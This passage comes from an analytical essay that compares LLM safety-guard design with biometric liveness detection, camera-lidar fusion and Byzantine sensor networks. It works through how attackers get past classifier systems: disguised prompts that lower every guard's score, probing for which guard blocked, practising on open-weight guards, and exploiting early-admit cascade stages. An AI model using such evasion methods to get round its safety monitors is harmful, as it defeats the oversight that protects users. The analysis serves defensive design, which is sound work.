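(1 − w) × zero-effort impostors accepted + w × spoofs accepted.

On the first sensor, with a leading commercial matcher and the strict liveness setting, the gate lowered the overall equal error rate only when w was above about 20%. Below that, the system did better with the liveness detector off or set more leniently. This criterion weights false acceptances and false rejections equally, so a bank might still want the gate even when attacks are rarer than that.

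Competitions long overlooked this trade-off. Until 2019, LivDet tested liveness detectors only on their own. *LivDet in Action* (2019) describes the first round in which entrants also submitted a score combining liveness with matching. According to Micheletto and colleagues, the best three integrated systems had an average equal error rate of 4.85%, compared with 0.882% for a leading matcher in its worst test without spoofs.

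The performance of liveness detectors also depends on which fakes they were trained on. The 2019 winner did much worse on the 2017 test set, largely because its training set included no fakes made of gelatin, one of the cheapest and most widely available materials.

### Guards for harm and guards for jailbreaks

Some guards detect whether a prompt seeks something harmful, and others detect whether it is an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. This resembles the division between matcher and liveness detector. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tested a small guard of the same name that makes both judgements. It has 0.3 billion parameters and produces several outputs in one pass. For a prompt, these include a safe-or-unsafe verdict, any of 14 categories of harm, and any of 11 jailbreak strategies.

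Override rules join the outputs. If the harm output or the jailbreak output is anything other than "benign", it can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe", but never the reverse. This is the any-flag rule again. The researchers added the overrides separately and together and measured F1 scores on five sets of prompts:

| Rule | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
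|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdict only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| With harm override | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| With jailbreak override | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| With both | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

Both overrides improved results on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where many prompts are clearly harmful and extra flags are usually right, but worsened them on OpenAI Moderation, which contains more borderline prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues left the jailbreak override out of their default rule because adding it to the harm override lowered the average from 87.7 to 87.3.

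For responses, they tested only the harm override, since jailbreak strategies apply to prompts. The override raised the F1 score on HarmBench from 88.9 to 91.0 and lowered it slightly on the other three sets, so the average stayed at 82.7.

The averages depend heavily on which test sets go into them, and a service with mostly harmless traffic wouldn't resemble any of the five. The ablation also has the same weakness as the face comparison. Nobody readjusted the thresholds after adding an override, so we can't tell from it whether an override works better than making the safety verdict stricter.

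The training labels may explain why the jailbreak output added so little. Zaratiana and colleagues automatically gave every safe prompt the jailbreak label "benign" and asked a language model to assign one of the 11 strategies to every unsafe prompt. As described, this procedure labels a prompt as a jailbreak exactly when the safety label is "unsafe". A liveness detector learns to tell live fingers from fakes regardless of whose fingers they are. In GLiGuard's training, any harmless prompt written like a jailbreak was labeled "benign", so the jailbreak output had little chance to learn to tell jailbreak wording from harmful content. All the outputs also come from the same network reading the same text, which makes shared errors likely.

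### A disguised prompt is still text

Better labels would not make a jailbreak guard equivalent to a liveness detector. If both guards work as intended and the disguise succeeds in fooling the harm guard, the verdicts are:

| Prompt | Harm guard | Jailbreak guard | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plainly worded | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Harmful, plainly worded | Flag | Admit | Block |
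| Harmful, disguised | Admit | Flag | Block |
| Harmless, oddly written | Admit | Flag | Admit |

The last row has no biometric counterpart. Micheletto and colleagues treat it as impossible for a genuine user to present a fake of their own finger, so a reliable liveness alarm is enough to reject someone. But harmless users write role-play, quote strange documents and copy prompt templates from the internet. GLiGuard, for example, flagged a request for marketing help because it opened with a phrase typical of jailbreaks. The last two rows have the same verdicts but opposite correct decisions, so no rule based only on the verdicts can get both right.

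Even a perfect jailbreak guard would therefore cause false refusals under the any-flag rule, whereas a perfect liveness detector would add no false rejections. If 1% of harmless prompts look like jailbreaks, the guard adds up to one percentage point to the false refusal rate, ten times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed its classifiers.

A jailbreak guard may be more useful as evidence of how far to trust the harm guard. Suppose that a prompt's unusual form is 20 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones, and that the harm guard's score has a likelihood ratio of 0.01, strongly suggesting that the prompt is harmless. Multiplying the two gives 0.2. But if disguises of this form fool the harm guard 90% of the time, its low score means much less. The corrected ratio is

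20 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 18.

If 1% of traffic is harmful, and wrongly blocking a prompt is as bad as wrongly allowing one, a ratio of 18 is too low to block the prompt, so odd but harmless prompts still pass. If a third guard adds independent evidence with a ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 180 and the system blocks the prompt. However, the attacker influences the 90% figure, and the developer can only estimate it from attacks already seen.

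A fake finger differs physically from a real one, so a liveness detector can measure something the forger finds hard to control, such as a pulse. A jailbreak guard has no comparable signal to measure, because its only input is the wording of the prompt, which the attacker chooses.

Spoof-aware fusion assumes that the designer knows roughly how often attackers will target each detector and how their fakes will score. A developer of safety classifiers doesn't know this when attackers adapt, but can still measure how many false refusals a fusion rule causes on ordinary traffic. Gating on liveness assumes that legitimate users never present fakes and that the two detectors err independently on real traits and on fake ones. The first assumption fails for safety classifiers because harmless users write odd prompts, and there is little reason to expect two classifiers that read the same text to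 err independently.

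## Attacks that deceive several sensors at once, and sensors the attacker controls

A fake finger doesn't change the impostor's face, so a system that also checks the face still has one unaltered source of evidence. An attacker can remove that protection by making a single object that deceives several sensors, or by taking control of some sensors and choosing what they report. Driverless-car researchers have tested such objects, and sensor-network researchers have worked out how many compromised sensors a system can tolerate.

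### One object that camera and lidar both miss

Many driverless cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Their designers assumed that an attacker could not fool both at once, so at least one would always detect an obstacle. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption by altering the shapes of ordinary objects, such as traffic cones, by a few centimetres so that neither the camera's detector nor the lidar's would detect them. People in a survey generally thought the altered cone looked as innocent as a normal one.

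An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object. This amounts to testing the any-flag rule, with "obstacle" as the flag. A successful attack therefore defeats every rule that needs at least one detection to report an obstacle.

| Test | Unaltered object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded road scenes per object | Detected in all | Missed by both sensors in 91–100% |
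| Real car, lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road, both sensors | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 |
| Driving simulator | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The designed changes hid a cone from both detectors in all 100 recorded scenes, while random changes of about the same size hid it in 8. A low rate of joint misses on randomly damaged objects therefore does not predict how often both detectors will miss an object designed to deceive them.

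The researchers knew every detail of the detectors they attacked, which a real attacker might not. However, objects designed for one pair of detectors also worked against other pairs about 75% of the time. The study covered only systems that merge the detectors' outputs by fixed rules and included no full-scale road test with both sensors.

Existing defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect, and retraining a camera detector on altered objects cut it to 69%. Neither test involved an attacker who had adapted to the defence.

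Research on fused systems has grown slowly since then. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars' perception and found that most attacked a single sensor. It found no defences that checked whether sensors were consistent with each other. Such a check might not be enough. In one study it describes, objects interfered with lidar, camera and radar together, and in another, the false evidence was consistent between camera and lidar.

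Physical attacks are also hard to reproduce. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to differences in hardware and the small number of studies that share their code. Their simulated object worked against a real lidar after they printed it, but they did not test a camera alongside the lidar. *ATLAS* (2026) offers a common benchmark for another kind of attack, which deceives the lidar with false laser returns, and includes systems that fuse lidar with cameras.

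### What different sensors still cost the attacker

Stickers and paint change what a camera records but barely affect lidar, and nobody had shown that lasers aimed at a lidar would also fool a camera's detector. Cao and colleagues chose to alter an object's shape because both sensors respond to it. They had to model both sensors, keep the object printable, and make the attack work from many distances and angles, and each requirement ruled out some designs. The cone escaped detection in all 100 scenes when they could move each point on its surface up to 2 cm in any dimension, in 93 when the limit was 1 cm, and in 76 when it was 0.5 cm.

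An attacker doesn't always need to fool both sensors and, as with fingerprints and faces, gains most by fooling the one the system relies on most. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated attacks on one sensor at a time in five systems that fuse a camera with radar. Moderate disturbances of the camera image severely degraded the results, while disturbances of the radar data degraded them much less. The researchers attribute this to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera and their filtering of radar data.

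Two guards that read the same prompt are more like two cameras pointed at the same cone than like a camera and a lidar. They may use different models and training data, but any change to the text reaches both, so the attacker doesn't have to find a property that affects two physically different instruments.

### Sensors that report falsely

A sensor under an attacker's control is called "Byzantine". The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a battle plan although some may be traitors. *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013) traces the puzzle to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. The thesis *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) separates attacks on what sensors observe from attacks on the sensors themselves and on the reports they send.

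An attacker who rewrites a prompt changes only the guard's input. The guard still outputs the result it calculates, but from text the attacker designed. To control the guard, an attacker would have to tamper with its software or training data. A guard built from a general language model is a borderline case, since it might follow instructions in the text it is judging.

#### Why half the sensors are enough

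Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, derive the share of captured sensors at which a fusion center learns nothing. In terms of guards, suppose that each one misses a share m of harmful inputs and refuses a share f of harmless ones. Their errors are conditionally independent. Each guard has a probability α of being under the attacker's control, independently of the others, and a captured guard inverts its verdict. The fusion center knows α but not which guards are captured. The probability that it receives a flag from any given guard is then

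- for a harmful input: (1 − α)(1 − m) + αm
- for a harmless input: (1 − α)f + α(1 − f)

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

(1 − 2α)(1 − m − f).

When α is one half, the difference is zero. Every guard then sends a flag half the time, whatever the input, and the likelihood ratio of any set of verdicts is 1. The fusion center can do no better than decide from the share of traffic that is harmful. Adding more guards of the same kind doesn't help, because their verdicts don't depend on the input either.

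When the attacker controls fewer than half of the guards, the reports still contain information, but much less. Suppose an honest guard flags 90% of harmful inputs and 2% of harmless ones. If the attacker captures 40% of the guards and reverses their reports, the fusion center receives a flag from a randomly chosen guard on 58% of harmful inputs and 40.4% of harmless ones.

The result depends on what the captured sensors do and know. If they invert only 80% of their verdicts, the attacker needs 62.5% of them. Marano, Matta and Tong (2009), in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, assumed that captured sensors cooperate and know the true answer. Such sensors can flag every harmless input and no harmful one, which makes the reports useless once

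α = (1 − m − f) / (2 − m − f).

For the same guards, this is 46.8%. For worse guards that miss 30% of harmful requests and refuse 20% of harmless ones, it is only 33%, because the honest verdicts contain less information for the attacker to cancel.

The assumption that the attacker captures each sensor independently also matters. Suppose we know that exactly one of the two guards feeding the fusion center is inverted, but not which one. Their verdicts then agree on 18% of harmful inputs and 3.9% of harmless ones, so agreement is still some evidence of harm.

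Reports with more than two levels make the attack harder. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, Nadendla and colleagues (2013) found that security improved greatly as the number of levels grew. If captured sensors replace each report with one of the other levels at random, the attacker needs (M − 1)/M of the sensors for M levels, which is 50% for two levels and 75% for four. But an attacker who knows how the honest reports are distributed may need fewer. If harmful inputs produce high scores exactly as often as harmless ones produce the corresponding low scores, the attacker can swap high and low reports and again needs only half the sensors.

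#### Why the limit is different for guards

A simple vote shows why sensor networks need an honest majority. Suppose honest sensors never err, t of n sensors are captured, and the system raises an alarm when at least k sensors flag. The captured sensors can cause a false alarm by themselves unless k is greater than t. They can also block a real alarm by staying silent unless k is at most n − t. Both conditions can hold only if t is less than half of n.

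Someone who writes a harmful prompt usually wants to avoid flags and has no reason to cause them on other people's harmless prompts. Only the second condition then applies, and the any-flag rule satisfies it as long as one guard still works. Suppose each guard misses 10% of harmful prompts and refuses 2% of harmless ones. An attacker who can only suppress flags on harmful prompts must fool about 98% of the guards before flags are no more common on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. A majority vote fails when far fewer guards are fooled. If four of seven always admit the attacker's prompts, the other three cannot produce the four flags needed to block one.

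The one-half limit is therefore too pessimistic for a guard system under the any-flag rule. But there is also less reason to expect the number of fooled guards to stay below any limit. Capturing another device in a sensor network normally takes extra effort, whereas one rewritten prompt reaches every guard at once. If it fools four of them, it may fool the fifth with no extra effort.

### Reputation schemes

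Many sensor networks try to find the captured sensors by observing them over time. The thesis describes several versions:

- Counting disagreements: the fusion center counts how often each sensor contradicts the final decision and drops those with too many contradictions. With majority voting and fewer than 40% of sensors captured, one such scheme removed attackers with a probability above 95% and almost never removed honest sensors.
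- Tracking trust and consistency: another scheme removes a sensor only if its trust score and a separate measure of consistency both fall too low. The researchers tested it against only one attacker.
- Weighting: the system reduces the influence of unreliable sensors without removing them.
- Comparing statistics: the fusion center removes sensors whose reports don't have the statistics expected of honest ones. This can work even when most sensors are captured, but it fails if the attackers' reports have the same statistics as honest ones.

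A guard that inverted all its verdicts would be easy to detect from the share of inputs it flags. If 99% of traffic is harmless, an uncompromised guard that flags 2% of harmless inputs flags about 3% of all traffic, while an inverted one flags about 97%.

A guard that fails only on an attacker's prompts is much harder to find. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a service's prompts comes from the attacker. In a million prompts, these cause at most 10 contradictions, while an ordinary false refusal rate of 0.1% causes about 1,000. If every guard misses the attacker's prompts, they cause none. Reputation schemes assume that a bad sensor misbehaves often and that the final decision is usually right when it does, and neither assumption holds for a guard that fails only on an attacker's prompts.

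A different approach is to secure a few sensors. López-Valcarce and Romero (2017) observe that false data from captured sensors can drive the probability of detection as low as the attacker likes. They propose detectors that use a small trusted subset, and show how to calculate the number of trusted sensors needed for a given level of performance. Although a guard's software can be trusted in this sense, its evidence can't be trusted if the attacker wrote the text it reads.

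### Minimax design

A minimax design minimizes the harm from the worst attack in a set the designer specifies. *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (Gül and Zoubir, 2016) applies this idea to a sensor network whose designer doesn't know how often the signal is present. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the design makes their rates equal, so that the total error rate is the same however often the signal is present. With identical, independent sensors set this way, a majority vote among four is no more accurate than a majority vote among three.

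This protects against the possibility that nearly all traffic is harmful. It seems suited to guards because attackers decide how many harmful prompts to send, but a large chatbot service can rule that possibility out. Under the bell-curve assumption, a guard that misses 10% of harmful prompts and refuses 2% of harmless ones would have to change both error rates to 4.8%. A service with ten million harmless requests a day would then refuse about 480,000 of them.

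A more useful set of attacks contains one attack on each guard. Suppose that a strong and a weak guard, whose average scores for harmful and harmless inputs are four and two standard deviations apart, run under the any-flag rule. Together they may refuse 2% of harmless inputs. The attacker can make either guard admit everything, but can't fool both:

| Harmless inputs each guard refuses | Misses, no attack | Misses, strong guard fooled | Misses, weak guard fooled |
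|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 3.0% | 63% | 4.7% |
| Strong 0.1%, weak 1.9% | 9.6% | 53% | 18% |

The worst case is always an attack on the strong guard, so a designer who wants to minimize the worst-case miss rate gives nearly all the permitted false refusals to the weak guard. This lowers the worst-case miss rate by 10 percentage points, but it more than triples the misses when neither guard has been fooled. If the attacker can fool both guards, neither way of dividing the false refusals helps.

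A fusion center can make far fewer errors if it is given the number of captured sensors. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10 sensors over 10 rounds. When the fusion center was given only each sensor's 40% chance of being captured, and captured sensors inverted every report, it decided wrongly 26.6% of the time. When it was told that exactly four were captured, the error rate was 0.11%, because it could identify the inverted sensors and flip their reports back. The attacker then did best by inverting a random half of the captured sensors' reports, which made those reports useless but raised the error rate to only about 1%.

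Those results assume the fusion center knows how often the captured sensors send false reports. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015), the same researchers drop this assumption and treat the problem as a game in which the fusion center guesses the rate and the attackers choose it without knowing the guess. In their simulations, the resulting rule made fewer errors than earlier schemes that removed suspicious sensors. The rule still needed some information about how many sensors might be captured, such as the expected number or an upper limit of less than half the sensors.

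The thesis also describes a game closer to the situation of guards. The attacker alters the observations only when something is wrong, and the fusion center has to keep false alarms below a fixed rate. In a very large network, the fusion center's best strategy doesn't depend on what the attacker does, and learning which sensors are under attack gives it no advantage. However, the game limits how far the attacker can distort the observations. Guard developers don't know how to express such a limit for text, since an attacker can change almost every word of a prompt and keep its meaning.

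### One text, every score

The effect of a shared input is easiest to see with scores. Take seven guards that would each miss 10% of harmful inputs while refusing 2% of harmless ones, with bell-curve scores and independent errors. The system averages their scores and also refuses 2% of harmless inputs. Now suppose that a rewrite lowers every guard's average score for harmful prompts by the same number of standard deviations:

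| Drop in every guard's score | Misses, one guard | Misses, seven guards averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Almost none |
| 1 | 39% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |
| 3.34 | 98% | 98% |

Seven guards resist a moderate attack far better than one. But once the rewritten prompts score like harmless ones on every guard, seven guards, or even a thousand, are no better than one. If the attack had this effect on only three of the seven guards, the system would miss about 0.1% of harmful prompts. These figures are optimistic about the seven guards, because real guards' errors are likely to be correlated even without an attack.

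What the attacker has to preserve limits how far a rewrite can lower all the scores. A reshaped traffic cone must still be solid enough to damage a car, and a rewritten prompt must still get a useful harmful answer from the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising a prompt can make the answer less accurate, but this limit isn't fixed, because a more capable protected model may lose less accuracy.

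An attacker has more conditions to meet when guards check different inputs. To get past both a prompt guard and a response guard, the attacker needs a harmless-looking prompt that produces a harmless-looking but useful answer. A probe adds another condition because the model must represent the request internally to answer it, although the probe may not recognize that representation. These guards resemble a camera and lidar more closely than two prompt guards do, but Cao and colleagues found that one property, shape, affected both sensors. A prompt likewise influences both the response and the internal states, so using different inputs makes a joint failure harder to cause but doesn't rule it out, and only testing the safeguards together can show how much harder it is.

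### Visible scores and repeated attempts

A biometric matcher can leak information through its scores. In a "hill-climbing" attack, an impostor presents an artificial sample, makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. The usual advice is to return only "accept" or "reject", or at least to round the scores.

Suppose a simplified matcher compares 20 yes-or-no features and accepts only if all of them match. If it reveals the number of matches, an impostor can test one feature at a time and needs at most 21 attempts. If it reveals only the decision, the impostor must try complete combinations, which takes more than 500,000 attempts on average. Real matchers accept imperfect matches, so the difference is smaller in practice. Rounding the revealed score slows the impostor down, but changing several features at once can still move the score to the next visible level.

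Most chatbot users see neither scores nor the name of the guard that blocked their prompt. Naming the guard would help an attacker even without a score. Getting past two independent guards that each miss 10% of harmful prompts takes 100 random attempts on average. If the system named the guard, and the attacker could work on getting past one without losing progress against the other, the average would fall to about 20. This is harder when both guards read the same text, because a change that gets the prompt past one guard can make the other block it.

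Hiding the output doesn't help if the attacker can run the same guard elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight guard such as Llama Guard and calculate its scores without sending the service a prompt. A secret guard may still be vulnerable if it resembles a public one, much as objects designed to fool one pair of driving detectors often fooled another pair. Unlike a door lock, a chatbot also gives the attacker information through its responses. When a harmful prompt gets through, the attacker can judge from the answer how useful the disguise was, and if a guard stops a response partway, the stopping point is a clue to what triggered it.

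The remaining defence is to limit attempts. A door can lock after a few failed matches, but a chatbot that suspended users after three refusals would suspend many innocent ones over time. Suppose an ordinary user sends 1,000 harmless prompts a month and the false refusal rate is 0.1%. The user gets one refusal a month on average and has about a 0.4% chance of five or more, if the refusals are independent. They often won't be, since a toxicology student may trigger the same guard every day. A service could send accounts with five refusals in a month to a human reviewer instead of suspending them.

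Such a limit would have mattered in Anthropic's test, in which 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability. If one attempt in ten had raised a flag and each account had been limited to five flags, the testers would have needed about 4,000 accounts. But attackers can open many accounts, and linking them is a different problem from judging a prompt. The limit also counts only attempts that at least one guard flags, so it doesn't prevent attackers from practicing on a private copy or reusing a disguise that already works.

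The one-half result assumes identical sensors with independent errors, each equally likely to be under the attacker's control. Reputation schemes and minimax rules assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt or how far the attacker can distort the evidence. Guards that read the same prompt don't meet these assumptions, because one text can affect them all and nobody has established a limit on how many it can fool. Guards that read different material come closer to meeting them, but only if it is hard to write a prompt that deceives all the guards and still produces a useful answer. Hiding scores and limiting attempts work only if the attacker has to practise on the service itself, and an attacker can practise elsewhere when a copy of the guard, or a similar one, is public.

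## Detectors in sequence: cascades, early stopping and the order of checks

Running several guards on every prompt wastes compute, because most prompts are harmless and one guard could admit them. *Personal identity verification by serial fusion of fingerprint and face matchers* (Roli, 2009) describes a similar problem in biometrics, where a parallel system is as slow as its slowest matcher and requires every trait from every user, even those whom one trait would easily identify. In serial fusion, the first detector decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the next.

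### Stages that can only block and stages that can admit

In a block-only sequence, any stage can block an input, so only inputs that pass every stage are admitted. In an early-admit sequence, the first stage can admit an input without later stages checking it.

Take a cheap guard that costs 1 unit per input, misses 10% of harmful inputs and refuses 2% of harmless ones, followed by a strong guard that costs 10 units, misses 5% and refuses 1%. Assume that their errors are conditionally independent and that nearly all traffic is harmless. The block-only sequence gives:

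- miss rate = m₁m₂ = 0.5%
- false refusal rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 2.98%
- cost per harmless input = c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂ = 10.8 units

These are the error rates of the any-flag rule. Running both guards on every input would use 11 units, so the sequence saves almost nothing. Only inputs that the first guard blocks skip the strong one. Reversing the order changes the total to 10.99 units and leaves the error rates the same.

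In the early-admit sequence, the cheap guard's flag only refers an input to the strong guard. A mistaken flag wastes compute but refuses nobody, so the designer can lower the cheap guard's threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, if it flags 10% of harmless inputs instead of 2%, it misses only 2% of harmful ones. With r for the share of harmless inputs referred:

- miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂ = 6.9%
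- false refusal rate = r × f₂ = 0.1%
- cost per harmless input = c₁ + r × c₂ = 2 units

The sequence makes the same decisions as the all-flag rule with a fifth of the strong guard's compute. The designer can also lower the strong guard's threshold until the system refuses 1% of harmless inputs. The sequence then misses 2.35% of harmful inputs, compared with 5% for the strong guard alone at the same false refusal rate. Real gains would be smaller, since guards often wrongly flag the same harmless inputs. The system also misses at least the 2% of harmful inputs that the first guard lets through, however good the strong guard is.

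A fingerprint system that checks liveness and then identity accepts only users who pass both checks, so the false rejections from each check add up. *Fingerprint recognition with embedded presentation attacks detection* (2021) cites results in which the share of genuine users accepted fell by 40% or more. *Fusion of fingerprint presentation attacks detection and matching* (Micheletto, 2023) turns the error formulas for such a system into a simulator, so designers can compare thresholds before building anything. Developers of safety classifiers could do the same, but only if they also measured how the classifiers' errors overlap.

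### Wald's sequential test

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the system updates the likelihood ratio after each observation. It blocks if the ratio reaches an upper limit A, admits if the ratio falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise takes another observation, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

The designer's target error rates determine the limits. Any series of observations that ends in a block is at least A times as probable for a harmful input as for a harmless one. Adding up the probabilities of all such series gives 1 − m ≥ A × f, so A can be at most (1 − m) / f. By the same reasoning, B must be at least m / (1 − f). Wald's test uses these two bounds as its limits, which works well when the ratio doesn't jump far past them.

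Suppose a system has many guards that each miss 20% of harmful inputs and refuse 20% of harmless ones, with independent errors. Each flag multiplies the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless by 4, and each pass divides it by 4. If the system stops once the numbers of flags and passes differ by three, it is wrong on 1 input in 65 (1.5%) and uses 4.8 verdicts on average. A majority vote needs 11 guards to do as well. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) credits Wald with showing that stopping this way takes fewer observations on average than any fixed-size test with the same error rates.

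But the test ends after three admissions in a row, so an attacker who knows the order only has to fool the first three guards. To be sure of beating the majority vote, the attacker would have to fool six.

### Serial biometric systems under spoofing

The example system with a fingerprint matcher and a weaker face matcher shows how much the arrangement matters. Four of its possible designs combine the traits as follows, and a fifth rejects users who fail either check:

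- Sum and likelihood ratio: the parallel rules described earlier.
- Fingerprint first: accept a fingerprint score of 0.55 or more, reject one below 0.45, and otherwise require a face score of 0.525.
- Face first: accept a face score of 0.65 or more, reject one below 0.30, and otherwise require a fingerprint score of 0.507.
- Reject-only: require 0.45 for the fingerprint, then 0.38 for the face.

All of them reject 2% of genuine users. The fakes are perfect copies of one trait.

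| System | Zero-effort impostors accepted | SFAR, fake finger | SFAR, fake face | Genuine users who must present both traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, sum | 1.4% | 74% | 22% | 100% |
| Parallel, likelihood ratio | 0.8% | 88% | 6% | 100% |
| Serial, fingerprint first | 1.3% | 94% | 5% | 6% |
| Serial, face first | 2.2% | 82% | 32% | 69% |
| Serial, reject-only | 3.9% | 58% | 7% | 99% |

A serial system can therefore be less robust than a parallel one when the attacker fakes only the best trait. The fingerprint-first system accepts most fake fingers before it checks the impostor's face. Early acceptance causes this, since the reject-only sequence, which can't accept anyone after the first check, accepts far fewer fake fingers. However, the reject-only sequence sends almost everyone to the second check and accepts more ordinary impostors.

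Putting the best matcher first settles the most cases at the first check, but it also makes it easy for an attacker to guess which matcher to target. Akhtar describes knowledge of which biometric is most accurate as a strategic asset for an attacker. Starting with the face instead of the fingerprint makes a fake finger less effective, but most genuine users then have to present both traits.

The comparison can reverse when the attacker fakes every trait, but the difference here is small. If both fakes are mediocre, the fingerprint-first system accepts 30% of attackers and the sum rule accepts 31%.

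*Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric systems under spoofing attacks* (Roli, Fumera and Marcialis, 2012) compared serial and parallel systems using actual fake faces and fingerprints rather than simulated attacks. Both were vulnerable to an attack on a single trait. Serial systems could still offer a good balance of accuracy, verification time and robustness, so the finding does not justify always running matchers in parallel.

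### Why an early-admit guard is a weak point

If an attacker raises the first guard's miss rate in the earlier example to 90% without affecting the strong guard, the block-only sequence misses 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the attacker's prompts. The early-admit sequence misses 90.5%, because the first guard admits 90% of them without passing them to the strong guard. The guard that decides whether a prompt gets a further check is also usually the smallest, since the savings depend on it using little compute.

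*False Floors* (2026) examined a related design, in which a router sends each request to a cheap language model, or to a more expensive one if it predicts a risk. With one cheap model, this escalation lowered the rate of harm from 5.9% to 0.3%. In twelve other configurations, the cheap model caused no harm on its own, and escalation raised the rate by 0.27 percentage points. Escalation would give no protection against an attacker who could steer every attack to the cheap model, but the paper assumed this ability and did not test it. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) points out that each added decision boundary gives attackers another opening. Revealing which stage blocked a request can also help an attacker.

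### Guard cascades and what they save

Anthropic has published the most detailed compute figures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its earlier classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the protected model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than those classifiers, so the researchers used early-admit cascades to reduce it. The first cascade runs a small classifier on all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. This cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The final system starts with a probe, then uses the probe and a classifier together as its second stage. It cut compute by a factor of more than 40 and flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

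In the first cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, which sees 10% of the traffic. The small classifier therefore accounts for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) = 77% of the total, so shrinking the first stage saves more than referring less traffic. Using a probe as the first stage reduces its compute to almost nothing. Updating the larger classifier alone cut compute threefold, so the cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving.

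If the older pair's 23% overhead is a fair baseline, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different versions of the software.

The first cascade did not measurably weaken the defence. Testers found serious vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate per attempt as against the exchange classifier, although they took less time on average to find one. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on most questions in a domain, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Two features may have limited the harm from early admission. The small classifier keeps checking as the response grows, so an admission isn't final until the response ends. The researchers also set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal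 testing, though this protects against new attacks only to the extent that they resemble those.

In the cascade of Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a probe can admit or block an input early, without referring it to a language model. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash-Lite gave a lower weighted error than the language model alone, but referring more inputs beyond a certain point raised the error. The margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe they chose for further experiments missed 42% of adversarially rewritten attacks, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model can correct such a miss only if the attack's probe score is high enough for it to be referred.

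Other designs have more stages. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes three that can each block, allow or escalate: a pattern filter, a small classifier that runs on a CPU, and a 130-million-parameter model. The monitor in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) is a single polynomial that starts as a linear probe and computes higher-order terms only while its prediction remains uncertain.

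Uncertainty isn't always a good reason to refer an input, because the stronger guard may be no better on that input. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, limiting the share of inputs referred is equivalent to adding a fixed penalty for each referral. An input is worth referring if the expected reduction in error exceeds that penalty. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second probe to predict the benefit of referral. On four safety data sets, referring by predicted benefit beat referring by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. It even found inputs worth referring in groups where the model receiving the referrals was worse on average.

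### Choosing the next classifier for each prompt

A cascade has a fixed order, but Khalaf and colleagues let the order depend on the prompt and on the answers so far. They treat each language model classifier as a noisy measuring instrument, because it can give different answers about the same prompt. Their term "circuit" covers any procedure that queries some of these classifiers and turns their answers into a verdict, including majority votes and cascades.

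The best circuit comes from a dynamic program, which works backwards from the point where every classifier has answered. Let s be the answers received so far, e(s) the chance that the more likely verdict is wrong, cᵢ the cost of asking classifier i, and λ the weight given to cost. The lowest achievable loss from that point is

V(s) = the smaller of e(s) and the minimum over i of [ λcᵢ + P(i flags) × V(s and a flag) + P(i admits) × V(s and an admission) ].

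If e(s) is smaller, the circuit stops. Otherwise it asks the classifier that gives the minimum.

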